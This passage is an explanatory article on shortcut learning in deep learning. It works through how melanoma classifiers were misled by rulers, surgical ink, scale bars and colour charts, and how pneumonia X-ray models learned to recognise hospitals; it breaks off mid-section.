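# Deep learning systems that looked trustworthy and failed: lane markings, melanoma classifiers and hiring algorithms

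## How a model can be accurate for the wrong reason

Deep learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers use it to classify photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless, find lane lines in images from a car's camera, and rank job applications. Before release, they usually test the system on new examples, and a high score is the main reason to trust it. Several systems with high scores have still failed, sometimes because they had scored well by using a cue unrelated to the task, or because the examples recorded past discrimination and the software reproduced it.

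*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for cases in which a model relies on the wrong cue. One of its examples is a network that classifies cows well until it is shown a cow away from grassland, because it had learned to rely on the grass. Animals do this too. The paper describes laboratory rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, even though rats barely see colour, when they were in fact using the smell of the paint.

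### How developers train and score a network

A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps ("deep" refers to the number of steps) with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A skin classifier takes the pixel values of a photograph and produces a single score, which developers read as how likely the mole is to be malignant. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. Training then repeats the same loop many thousands of times. The network scores a batch of photographs that already have the right answers attached, called labels. A formula called the loss measures how far the scores are from the labels. A procedure called stochastic gradient descent then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes it. The network can therefore learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, even one that has nothing to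 do with skin or tumours.

A large network can also lower the loss by memorising individual photographs. Developers check for this with a held-out test, in which they split their photographs at random, train the network on one part and score it on the other.

To turn scores into decisions, someone picks a threshold, and the model flags every photograph that scores above it. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. Sensitivity is the share of true cases (here, cancers) that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases (here, harmless moles) that it clears. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

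### The ruler, worked through

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 mole photographs, 500 are malignant and 500 are benign. Doctors tend to measure moles that worry them, so a ruler appears in 80% of the malignant photographs (400) and only 10% of the benign ones (50). If a model learns to label a mole malignant whenever a ruler is present and benign otherwise, it classifies 400 malignant and 450 benign photographs correctly, for an accuracy of 85%. A held-out test set drawn at random from the same collection has rulers in nearly the same proportions, so the model scores about 85% there too. The developers see a normal-looking sensitivity of 80%, specificity of 90% and AUC of 0.85.

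Suppose a rule that flags cancer whenever a photograph contains a ruler is used at a clinic where 20 in every 1,000 patients have cancer. If staff put a ruler in every photograph, the rule flags everyone and is only 2% accurate, because it is wrong about the 980 patients without cancer. If no photograph contains a ruler, the rule flags no one. It then misses all 20 cancers but is 98% accurate, because it is right about the other 980 patients.

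| Where the rule runs | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, 50% cancers | 85% | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |
| Clinic, 2% cancers, ruler in every photograph | 2% | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Clinic, 2% cancers, no rulers | 98% | 0% | 100% | 0.5 |
| Clinic, 2% cancers, rulers as in the original collection | 89.8% | 80% | 90% | 0.85 |

The highest accuracy in the table, 98%, comes from a useless rule that catches no cancers in the clinic without rulers. Accuracy equals the share of cancers times the sensitivity, plus the share of non-cancers times the specificity, so where 2% of patients have cancer, specificity has 98% of the weight. A competent model that caught 85% of cancers and cleared 85% of harmless moles would be 85% accurate in that clinic, thirteen points below the useless rule. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless one also knows how common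 the cases were and which kinds of error the model made. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), which reviews 32 measures, adds the more technical criticism that at most thresholds that matter in a clinic, a model that gives the correct probabilities does not necessarily have the best accuracy.

The AUC is more informative here. It drops to 0.5 if every photograph has a ruler or if none does, because every patient then gets the same score. But only someone who measured the AUC in the clinic would see the drop, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee a reliable test either. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis* cites a study of prenatal screening for trisomy, an extra chromosome, in which standard screening had high accuracy and a high AUC but poor sensitivity, because nearly all the pregnancies were unaffected.

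Sensitivity and specificity are often considered steadier because they do not depend on how common a disease is, though they can vary with the mix of mild and severe cases, as *Predicting suicidality in people living with HIV in Uganda* points out. In the ruler example, they swung from one extreme to the other depending on what lay next to the mole.

The example also supplies the vocabulary. The link between rulers and cancer is a spurious correlation: it exists in the data but does not hold where the model will run. A model may or may not rely on such a link. If it does, the ruler has become a shortcut, a cue that the model uses because it predicts the label in the training data, although it is not what the task is about. Any difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use is a distribution shift. The clinic differed from the collection in how common cancer was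 and in how staff used rulers, and the last row of the table shows that the change in cancer rate alone would have left sensitivity and specificity untouched. External validation, a test on data from a place, device or time that contributed nothing to training, would have exposed the rule, provided the outside clinic had different ruler habits. (The ruler is not a fanciful choice: *ShortKit-ML*, which presents a framework for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging models, lists rulers among the visible artefacts that earlier work found such models can rely on.)

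### Why the held-out test shares the fault

Splitting a dataset at random puts the same accidental patterns in the training and test sets, so a model can score well on the test by relying on them. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures made the same way. When the shapes moved to different corners, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

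A network could solve that toy problem in at least three ways: by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. All three rules work on pictures drawn from the same source, so no test on such pictures can distinguish them. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The network also cannot infer from the training data which rule its makers intended. Its design matters a little. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, could not have relied on location, but it could still have used other shortcuts.

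In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained a network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that the patient's sex matched the diagnosis in 95% of them. On the dataset's standard test images, the network reached an AUC of 0.79, which is unremarkable but not alarming. On images where the link between sex and diagnosis was reversed, the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The researchers created the 95% link themselves, so the drop shows how much a strong correlation can affect a model, but not how often hospitals' own data contain one.

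### Why training settles on the easy cue

A shortcut goes unnoticed when it also works on the held-out test images. A network may rely on the ruler even when the mole is also in the picture, partly because of simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules even where more complicated ones fit as well or better.

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between two classes. It tests networks on datasets in which a simple and a complex feature compete. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit stacked on a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always with a truck, so either half gave the answer. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the images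 did not change the networks' performance, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. The networks could have used the photographs, since one of them got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues found a stranger result in data where the simple feature was the worse predictor. It could give the right answer 95% of the time, while each of the complex features could do so 100% of the time. Networks of six sizes all scored about 95% on the test data, and the shuffling check showed that they were using only the simple feature. When Shah and colleagues deleted that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. The datasets were artificial, built to make the effect stark, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that it holds more widely, but the results show that a network can miss the best evidence in its data.

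Would more data help? Geirhos and colleagues thought not, at least on its own, because large collections have systematic habits too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a more exact answer. They treat training as a search for the shortest message that would let someone else reconstruct the labels. The message has to describe the rule and then correct the rule's errors, so its length is

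total cost = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, N the number of training examples, and D the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With few examples L dominates and the simple rule wins. The complex rule takes over once N exceeds its extra description cost divided by its saving per example. To put invented numbers on it, if "what a melanoma looks like" takes 6,000 bits more to describe than "ruler", and saves 0.3 bits per photograph, the switch comes at 20,000 photographs. If the ruler predicted the label as well as the mole did, the saving would be zero and no number of photographs would bring the switch about.

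The same formula implies that past some larger N, it can become worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are peculiar to each source of data and useless elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits to which they had added colours (an easy, unreliable cue) and small watermarks (a hard one). The models relied most on the shape of the digit at intermediate amounts of data, then shifted to the watermarks as the data increased. Across the configurations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The theory assumes that a rule uses one kind of feature at a time, whereas real networks blend them and cross over gradually, so a hospital should not expect to compute a safe dataset size from it. Still, the theory suggests that collecting more data helps only within a certain range, and only if the new data weaken the cue.

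The order in which a network learns features also matters. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, early in training, a simplified kind of network learns a spurious feature faster than the intended one if the spurious feature is strong and common enough. In another simplified setting, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows that the easy feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it.

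In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can intervene before a network learns to rely on a shortcut. They laid a faint texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object and controlled how often the texture matched the object during training. They then tested the networks on conflict images, which combined an object of one class with the texture of another. Networks trained with textures that matched at chance level predicted the object's class for 30.5% of conflict images and the texture's class for 6.8%. When the texture had matched 75% of the time, the figures were 8.8% and 74.7%. When it had always matched, the networks predicted the texture's class every time.

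So early training with an unreliable cue protected the networks only briefly. Park and colleagues next trained all of them further on images in which texture predicted the object well. After one pass through those images, the best-protected networks classified 82.7% of conflict images by texture. After 48 passes, every network classified all of them that way. Blurring and degrading the training images did not help either, as long as the texture still revealed the object. The textures were artificial, and natural cues may have a weaker effect. Still, the experiment suggests that adapting a carefully trained network to local data can undo the benefits of its earlier training.

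In a companion experiment in the same paper, Park and colleagues left pretrained image networks unchanged and trained only a final classifier on top. As they raised the texture's reliability from chance to perfect, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 100% on test images where texture was as reliable as in training, but fell from 56.9% to 11.4% on conflict images. Anyone who chose the classifier with the highest score on the matched test images would have picked the one that did worst on the conflict images.

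### A cue in the data is not yet a cue in use

A suspicious correlation in the training data doesn't always become a shortcut. Müller and Berens also trained networks on handwritten digits, with the thickness of the pen stroke as the unwanted cue. Methods for suppressing the cue brought no substantial gain until more than 85% of the thick digits had the same label. At 98%, the best of these methods raised AUC by 25 to 30 points. The networks seem to have made little use of the correlation below a certain strength.

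A subtler version of the mistake is to assume that a network uses all the information it contains. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact such as the patient's age or hospital from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the fact can be decoded, but Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) stress in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that this does not show the network relies on it. The probe may also have found something merely correlated with the fact, and a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

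*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the information a probe can read from a network may differ from what the network uses to produce its answer. The paper studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing the values in those parts with others didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the values did change the answer, even though probes could recover little of the count from them.

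The best medical evidence comes from Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks to find disease on chest X-rays and varied how much information about the patient's age the networks retained. Even among networks from which a probe could read age equally well, to within about nine years, performance depended on age to very different degrees. It differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of the patient's life in networks trained on data where age and disease were unrelated, and by 47% in those trained on data where the sick were about eleven years older than the healthy.

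Brown and colleagues also examined a skin model that was much worse at spotting acne in older patients. Age was a likely shortcut, because acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest and the model encoded age strongly. Yet changing how much age information the model held did not systematically change the unfairness. This result does not firmly rule out a shortcut, because the correlation between age encoding and unfairness was −0.18 and just missed statistical significance, while a correlation of −0.22 in one of the X-ray experiments just reached it and was counted as a shortcut. Still, the acne case shows that unfair results, a skewed dataset and a decodable attribute do not, even together, prove that the attribute is the cause. A counterfactual test gives more direct evidence by comparing the model's output on two inputs that differ only in the suspected cue, such as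 images of the same mole with and without a ruler.

### Four kinds of failure

When a model learns a shortcut, the labels are correct but the model relies on the wrong cue, so it fails when that cue no longer predicts the label. A system that tested well can also fail because of other faults, which a search for a hidden cue may not find.

One kind of failure is a perception error in unusual conditions. For example, a driver-assistance system that looks for painted lane lines might steer along a strip of tar that shines like paint on a wet road under a low sun. The system was right to look for lane lines but misread the scene, perhaps because its training images included few like it. Such errors are not always clearly distinct from shortcuts. A network that has learned to detect "long bright stripe" instead of "lane line" has arguably taken a shortcut, and it may be impossible to tell from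 a crash report alone whether this happened.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err, often so slightly that people do not notice. Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor measure of this danger, because attackers need not use typical inputs. Shortcuts can make these attacks easier. Shah and colleagues computed a single small alteration that fooled a network across their stacked digit-and-photograph images, and 99.3% of it was in the digit half, the only half the network used. Geirhos and colleagues think adversarial examples are at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

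A model can also be accurate because its target records past discrimination. Geirhos and colleagues discuss a hiring tool that Amazon developed as a case of shortcut learning, while cautioning that only some unfair decisions by algorithms belong under that heading. The label in hiring data is usually a past human decision. If managers passed over women for years, the label "hired" reflects that history, and it can be predicted from a proxy, which is a feature that carries information about a protected trait, as the name of a women's college does about sex. The proxy will still predict the label in a held-out test and in next year's files from the same firm. It may well do so at a competitor with the same habits, in which case even external validation would not reveal the problem. A ten-term formula fitted to the same decisions would have the same fault, so deep learning is not essential to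 it. The remedy is to choose a different thing to predict, because better images or a larger sample would not help.

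## Rulers, ink and colour charts in melanoma classifiers

The ruler in the worked example has a real counterpart in the research that made skin cancer a showcase for deep learning. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) took a Google network already trained to sort about 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained it further on skin images from a collection of 129,450, covering 2,032 diseases. Most of the collection was ordinary photographs, but 3,374 were dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a handheld skin microscope called a dermatoscope.

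The researchers then compared the network with at least 21 board-certified dermatologists on three tasks: telling carcinomas from harmless growths, telling melanomas from harmless moles, and telling melanomas from harmless moles in dermoscopic images. Biopsies had established the diagnosis in every test case. For each image, the dermatologists decided whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient, which gave each of them one sensitivity and one specificity. The network had a pair of these values for every possible threshold, and the pairs formed a curve. Most of the dermatologists fell below the curve, so for each of them there was a threshold at which the network would have scored higher on both measures. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three tasks.

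*What is AI?*, a review of AI in dermatology, calls this a landmark study, and similar scores have since become common. *Deep Learning Algorithms in the Diagnosis of Basal Cell Carcinoma Using Dermatoscopy*, a meta-analysis on a common skin cancer, reports an AUC of 0.99 for the networks on internal test data, compared with 0.96 for dermatologists.

The comparison with the dermatologists used only 376 images, but the AUC changed by less than 0.03 when Esteva and colleagues ran the network on all 1,942 test images. They also made sure that no lesion (any abnormal patch of skin) appeared in both the training and validation sets. That guards against the network recognising patients it has memorised, but not against it relying on photographic habits shared across a whole collection. The test images came from Stanford's hospital, the University of Edinburgh and the archive of the International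 Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), all of which are among the sources listed for the full dataset.

### Where the ruler story comes from

Narla, Kuprel and colleagues reported the problem with rulers in 2018, not in the 2017 paper. In *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, a three-page commentary answering two letters to a dermatology journal, they wrote that their algorithm seemed more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when there was a ruler in the picture. They attributed this to rulers being more common beside malignant lesions in their data. They gave it as an example of how bias gets into such systems, but gave no figures for how many pictures had rulers, how far a ruler raised the score or how many diagnoses it changed.

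Retellings often omit the commentary and attribute the fault to the famous 2017 paper. Altmetric, a service that collects online mentions of research, lists under that paper a post about a well-known dermatology study in which "the model is using rulers to make predictions". In other versions, the network became a ruler detector, which is a much stronger claim than that it tended to score pictures with rulers higher. The attribution has some basis, since three of the commentary's five authors had also signed the 2017 paper, and the algorithm may well have been the same network or a close relative. But neither publication shows how much of the 2017 score depended on rulers.

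The system was also still experimental. In the Stanford News announcement, *Deep learning algorithm does as well as dermatologists in identifying skin cancer*, the dermatologist Susan Swetter, who co-wrote the paper, said the algorithm needed rigorous prospective validation before doctors or patients could use it. The best-known example of a shortcut in medical AI therefore comes from a passing remark by researchers about their own experimental system. The remark is credible, since they knew the data and had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in their work, but it doesn't show how large such an effect is.

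### Surgical ink on a commercial network

Dermatologists at Heidelberg University measured this kind of effect on a network already approved for sale. *Association between surgical skin markings in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) compared images of the same 130 lesions with and without surgical ink on the surrounding skin. Because the lesions were the same in both sets, a change in the results cannot be due to one set having lesions that were harder to diagnose.

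With ink, the network's specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, so false alarms among the 107 harmless moles in the set of 130 lesions rose from 17 to 58. The likely reason is the same as for rulers. Doctors draw on the skin around moles that worry them or that they plan to remove, so training pictures from clinics would show ink next to melanomas more often than next to ordinary moles. This explanation is inferred from the network's behaviour, not from a count of ink marks in its training images.

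Cropping the pictures to the lesion raised specificity to 97.2%, or three false alarms. The uncropped pictures without ink produced 17, so removing the ink can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps something else near the edges of those pictures had also raised the scores, or perhaps the network works better when the lesion fills the frame.

### Six makers' scale bars

The group then ran a similar experiment with rulers. Many dermatoscopes put a scale bar in the image, and its design varies by manufacturer. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added the scale bars of six manufacturers, one at a time, to images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. They ran these images and the unaltered originals, 910 in all, through Moleanalyzer-pro, a market-approved network made by the German company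 FotoFinder Systems and trained on more than 150,000 images.

Without a scale bar, the network had a specificity of 87.9%, a sensitivity of 87.0% and an AUC of 0.953, and it wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 harmless moles. Four of the six scale bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. With each of those four, the network wrongly flagged at least 60 moles, and with the worst it flagged all 107. Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7% throughout, so even with the worst bar the network missed at least one melanoma.

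Only two bars significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520, so at least two of the four bars that severely reduced specificity did not significantly affect how the network ranked the lesions. They seem to have raised most of the scores together, past the unchanged threshold. A clinic that used one of these bars in every picture could in principle recover most of the performance by choosing a higher threshold. This would not work if only some of its pictures had the bar, and no threshold would make a network with an AUC of 0.520 perform well.

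The reason for the network's reaction is less clear. If it had learned to associate rulers with melanoma because doctors measure suspicious moles, any ruler might be expected to cause false positives, yet two of the six did not significantly lower specificity. Those two designs may have been rare in the training images, or as common beside harmless moles as beside melanomas. Some bars may also have produced erratic scores because they were unfamiliar to the network, which would not be a shortcut in the strict sense. The result for a patient is the same, but a developer would fix a shortcut by removing the correlation between rulers and melanoma from the training data, and unfamiliarity by adding images with more kinds of ruler.

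With only 23 melanomas, the study was also too small to measure missed cancers precisely. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity on the unaltered images ran from 67.9% to 95.5%, so a moderate change could easily have gone undetected. The network did not rely on scale bars alone, because it caught 20 of the 23 melanomas in images without them. Winkler and colleagues recommended leaving scale bars out of images meant for a network unless its developers have taken specific measures against the effect. Researchers working on such measures have since reused the Heidelberg images. For example, *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) adds its own electronic rulers to them.

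### Diagnosing a lesion that is not in the picture

Ink and scale bars are specific cues that researchers chose to test. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, looked for hidden cues of any kind by removing the lesion from the images and checking whether a network could still distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions. They used 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from the ISIC archive.

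The researchers removed diagnostic information from the images in stages. First they blacked out the inside of each lesion but left its outline, which can still be informative because melanomas tend to have irregular borders. Next they covered the whole lesion with a black rectangle. A rectangle that fits the lesion still shows its size, so they then enlarged every rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, which hid about 70% of each 299-by-299 image. For each version, they trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way, using ten random splits of each collection.

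Performance declined from stage to stage, but even with 70% of the picture removed, the networks did much better than chance. As a check, Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested a network on entirely black images, and its AUC was 50%, which is chance level, as expected.

The paper's most striking claim is that these networks outscored dermatologists. The benchmark was an AUC of 67%, from a study in which 157 German dermatologists judged 100 dermoscopic images. The comparison is weak, partly because the networks and the dermatologists judged different images. The dermatologists saw 80 moles and 20 melanomas picked at random from the ISIC archive, whereas many of the networks' results come from the Atlas, whose editors probably chose clear examples for students. Bissoto and colleagues themselves report that a seven-point checklist, in which doctors add up points for a lesion's visible features,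 reaches an AUC of 91.7% on the Atlas images, so 91.7% is a fairer human benchmark for those images than 67%.

*Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging for Early Detection*, a systematic review, also includes a study in which 58 dermatologists averaged 0.79 on a different set of 100 images, so 67% is not a fixed measure of what dermatologists can do.

The scoring also favours the networks. The 157 dermatologists had an average sensitivity of 74.1% and an average specificity of 60%. For someone who gives only yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the mean of the two, which is 0.67 here. A network's AUC is calculated from its whole curve. The same review gives two points on the curve of a network that took the dermatologists' test: 74.1% sensitivity with 86.5% specificity, and 87.5% sensitivity with 60% specificity. If the network had been allowed only one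 yes-or-no answer per picture, its AUC would have been 0.80 at the first threshold or 0.74 at the second. Joining both points to the ends of the curve with straight lines gives 0.83. Part of any gap between the dermatologists' 0.67 and a network's AUC therefore comes from the way they are scored.

The comparison with chance still holds, and it shows that both collections contain information about the diagnosis outside the lesion. Some of that information could be legitimate. Lesions too big for the standard black rectangle kept a larger one, which still revealed their size, and the surrounding skin might reflect a patient's age or sun exposure. Bissoto and colleagues thought the visible remainder was unlikely to hold anything of medical value, and attributed the result to artefacts from the way the pictures were taken.

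Scores were lower when networks trained on the ISIC images were tested on the Atlas, but the networks still beat chance with the lesion hidden. The background cues therefore remained partly predictive in an external validation, possibly because the photos in the two collections were taken in similar ways.

In a further experiment, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on images showing only where experts had marked clinical features such as streaks and globules, with or without the original colours. These networks did worse than networks trained on pictures with the lesion blacked out. Adding the expert markings to the complete picture did not improve performance. The markings were fairly coarse, which may partly explain the result.

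The networks trained on pictures without lesions could learn only from the background, so their results don't prove that an ordinary melanoma classifier relies on it.

### Colour charts and missed cancers

Some images in the ISIC archive include a colour chart, a set of bright elliptical patches for calibrating the camera. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved 21,804 of the archive's images for *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*. They found charts in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

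They took VGG16, a standard image network, kept its early layers unchanged and trained the final layers on 80% of the images. The network classified a lesion as malignant when it estimated the probability of malignancy at above 0.4. On the held-out 20%, it had a sensitivity of 90.2% and a specificity of 75.0%. That specificity combined 99.9% on benign images with a colour chart and 53.7% on benign images without one.

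That gap alone does not prove that the charts caused it, because the pictures with charts may also have shown easier lesions. To separate the two explanations, Nauta and colleagues edited the test images without changing the trained network. They removed charts by inpainting, which uses a second network to fill the removed area with plausible skin. They also pasted charts from benign images into malignant ones. After discarding pictures in which the chart covered part of the lesion, they had 361 malignant images to compare with and without a chart.

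Their main measure of reliance is the mean absolute deviation,

MAD = (1/n) × Σ |p(edited image) − p(original image)|,

where n is the number of images and p is the probability that the network gives to the correct diagnosis. If editing moves one image from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.6 to 0.4, the MAD is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. A network that ignored the chart would score close to zero. Because the MAD ignores the direction of a change and whether it matters for the decision, Nauta and colleagues also counted how many images moved away from the correct diagnosis and how many crossed the threshold.

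Removing the chart from benign images gave a MAD of 0.268. The probability of a correct diagnosis fell for 99.7% of these images, and 21.1% became false alarms, lowering specificity from 99.9% to 78.8%. This is still far above the 53.7% for benign images that never had a chart, so the lesions photographed with charts do seem to have been easier to classify. The chart accounts for about 21 points of the 46-point gap between the two groups. Without charts in the images, overall specificity in the held-out test would have been roughly 65% instead of 75%.

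Pasting colour charts into malignant images did far more damage. The MAD was 0.462, and sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The network caught about 320 of the 361 cancers before the edit and 69 after it, so about 78% of the cancers it had classified correctly became misses. Nauta and colleagues give this figure as 69.5%, but that is the share of all 361 images.

To test whether the editing itself had caused the drops, Nauta and colleagues painted artificial skin over the same regions where they had pasted the charts. The large drops did not recur, so the charts caused them, not the loss of the image underneath.

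They then painted the charts out of the training images as well and trained a new network of the same design.

| Test images | Measure | Original network | Network trained on cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, with chart | Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Same images, chart painted out | Specificity | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, without chart | Sensitivity | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Same images, chart pasted in | Sensitivity | 19.1% | 51.2% |

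The repair worked almost completely on benign images, but on malignant ones a pasted chart still cut sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%. The new network could not have learned to associate charts with harmless lesions, because its training images contained no charts. Nauta and colleagues suspect that the bright patches were so unlike anything in those cleaned images that the network's output became unreliable.

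This complicates the original result. The new network, a rough control, lost 33 points of sensitivity without having learned a shortcut. The original network lost nearly 70 points, and the shortcut probably accounts for more than the difference of about 37, because that network had trained on thousands of charts and unfamiliarity with them would explain less of its loss. A large change in a network's output after an object is pasted into an image does not by itself prove that the network learned a shortcut, and the same caution applies to the Heidelberg scale bars.

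Painting over the charts may also have created a new cue, because only benign images had charts and so only benign images ended up with painted skin. Nauta and colleagues raise this worry and see little evidence for it, but one of their results supports it. When they painted over random regions of images without charts, the original network's sensitivity fell from 90.2% to 87.0%, while the new network's fell from 86.8% to 79.3%. The larger drop would be expected if the new network had begun to treat painted skin as a sign of a harmless lesion. Some of the random regions covered part of a lesion, which explains some of the loss for both networks, but not why the new one lost more than twice as much.

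### False alarms and false reassurance

Rulers and ink raise the classifier's cancer score and lead to false alarms, while colour charts lower it and lead to missed cancers.

The clinic from the worked example, with 20 cancers among 1,000 patients, gives an idea of the scale. If staff put ink next to every mole, the drop in specificity that the Heidelberg group measured would raise the number of false alarms from about 156 to about 531. If they put a colour chart in every picture, the drop in sensitivity that Nauta and colleagues measured would raise the number of missed cancers from about 2 to about 16. (The two results come from different networks and different sets of lesions, so the comparison is only illustrative.)

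A false alarm causes worry, a biopsy and perhaps a scar, but a clinic whose software flags half of all harmless moles will soon notice that the biopsies keep coming back clean. When the software misses a melanoma, the patient goes home reassured, and the mistake may be discovered only after the tumour has grown. Esteva and colleagues put the five-year survival rate at over 99% for melanomas detected at the earliest stage and about 14% for those detected at the latest. The colour chart is the least well known of these cues, but an error it causes has the worst consequences.

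Nauta and colleagues studied a network they had built for the purpose, not a product, so it is unclear how often the fault would do harm in practice. A clinic that never photographs colour charts would never trigger it. But they argue that nobody can guarantee a chart will never appear in a picture of a cancer, because whoever takes the picture does not yet know the diagnosis and has no reason to leave the chart out.

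### Does a ruler carry real information?

A network is arguably right to use a ruler as evidence, because an experienced doctor found the mole worrying enough to measure. In a hospital where doctors measure only suspicious moles, a model that uses the ruler will predict cancer better than one that doesn't.

But the doctor already has this evidence. In the worked example, rulers are eight times as common in malignant pictures as in benign ones, so a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by eight. If 2% of patients have cancer, that raises the probability for a measured mole to about 14%. Suppose the doctor's own examination gives the same estimate, and the software then raises an alarm because of the ruler. A doctor who treats the alarm as independent evidence of equal weight will multiply the odds by eight again and arrive at about 57%, although nobody has learned anything new about the mole.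 A hospital that wants a model to use clinical suspicion can record it in a separate field, where everyone can see that the model is using it.

The Heidelberg experiment with scale bars also separates the effect of the ruler from that of a doctor's suspicion. The researchers added the bars by computer to images of all 130 lesions, so a bar carried no information about what any doctor had thought. Specificity still fell sharply with four of the six bar designs.

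A ruler also provides useful information about size. Melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles, and a close-up without a scale doesn't show how large a lesion is. *GraphDerm* (2025) describes a system in which one model finds the ruler in the image and another estimates the physical scale of the pixels, which helps classify the lesion. A network that measured lesions this way would give different answers for small and large moles beside the same bar, but the commercial network flagged all 107 moles when shown with the worst of the six bars.

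Any information a ruler gives about a doctor's suspicion is also missing where such software might help most. The Stanford researchers hoped to put their algorithm on smartphones for people who live far from a dermatologist. When someone photographs a mole at home, no doctor has decided whether it was worth measuring, so a ruler in the picture shows only that the person had one available.

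## Shortcuts in X-ray models and in general models that read scans

The cues in X-rays and other scans are often harder to spot than a ruler beside a mole, because a hospital's equipment and software can leave traces across a whole image. Some cues are invisible even to experts. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that networks can tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally cannot do reliably.

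Such cues can get into X-ray data because disease is more common at some hospitals than at others, because treatment leaves visible equipment in the patient, or because researchers collect images of sick and healthy people from different places.

### Pneumonia models that recognise the hospital

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

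A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 on those from NIH alone. Its AUC on the Indiana images was 0.815.

The network could score higher on the combined set than on either part because the AUC compares pairs of sick and healthy patients, and in about three-quarters of the combined set's pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. A rule that always ranks Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients gets all of those pairs right without using anything in the lungs. Zech and colleagues calculated that this rule alone would have an AUC of 0.861.

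The network scored at least as high on X-rays from Indiana as it did within either training hospital, so it did not get worse at reading X-rays when it moved there. The 0.931 was inflated because the network could raise its score on the combined test by telling the hospitals apart.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the picture to show left and right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

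To test whether networks used this information to diagnose pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only the share of cases from each hospital.

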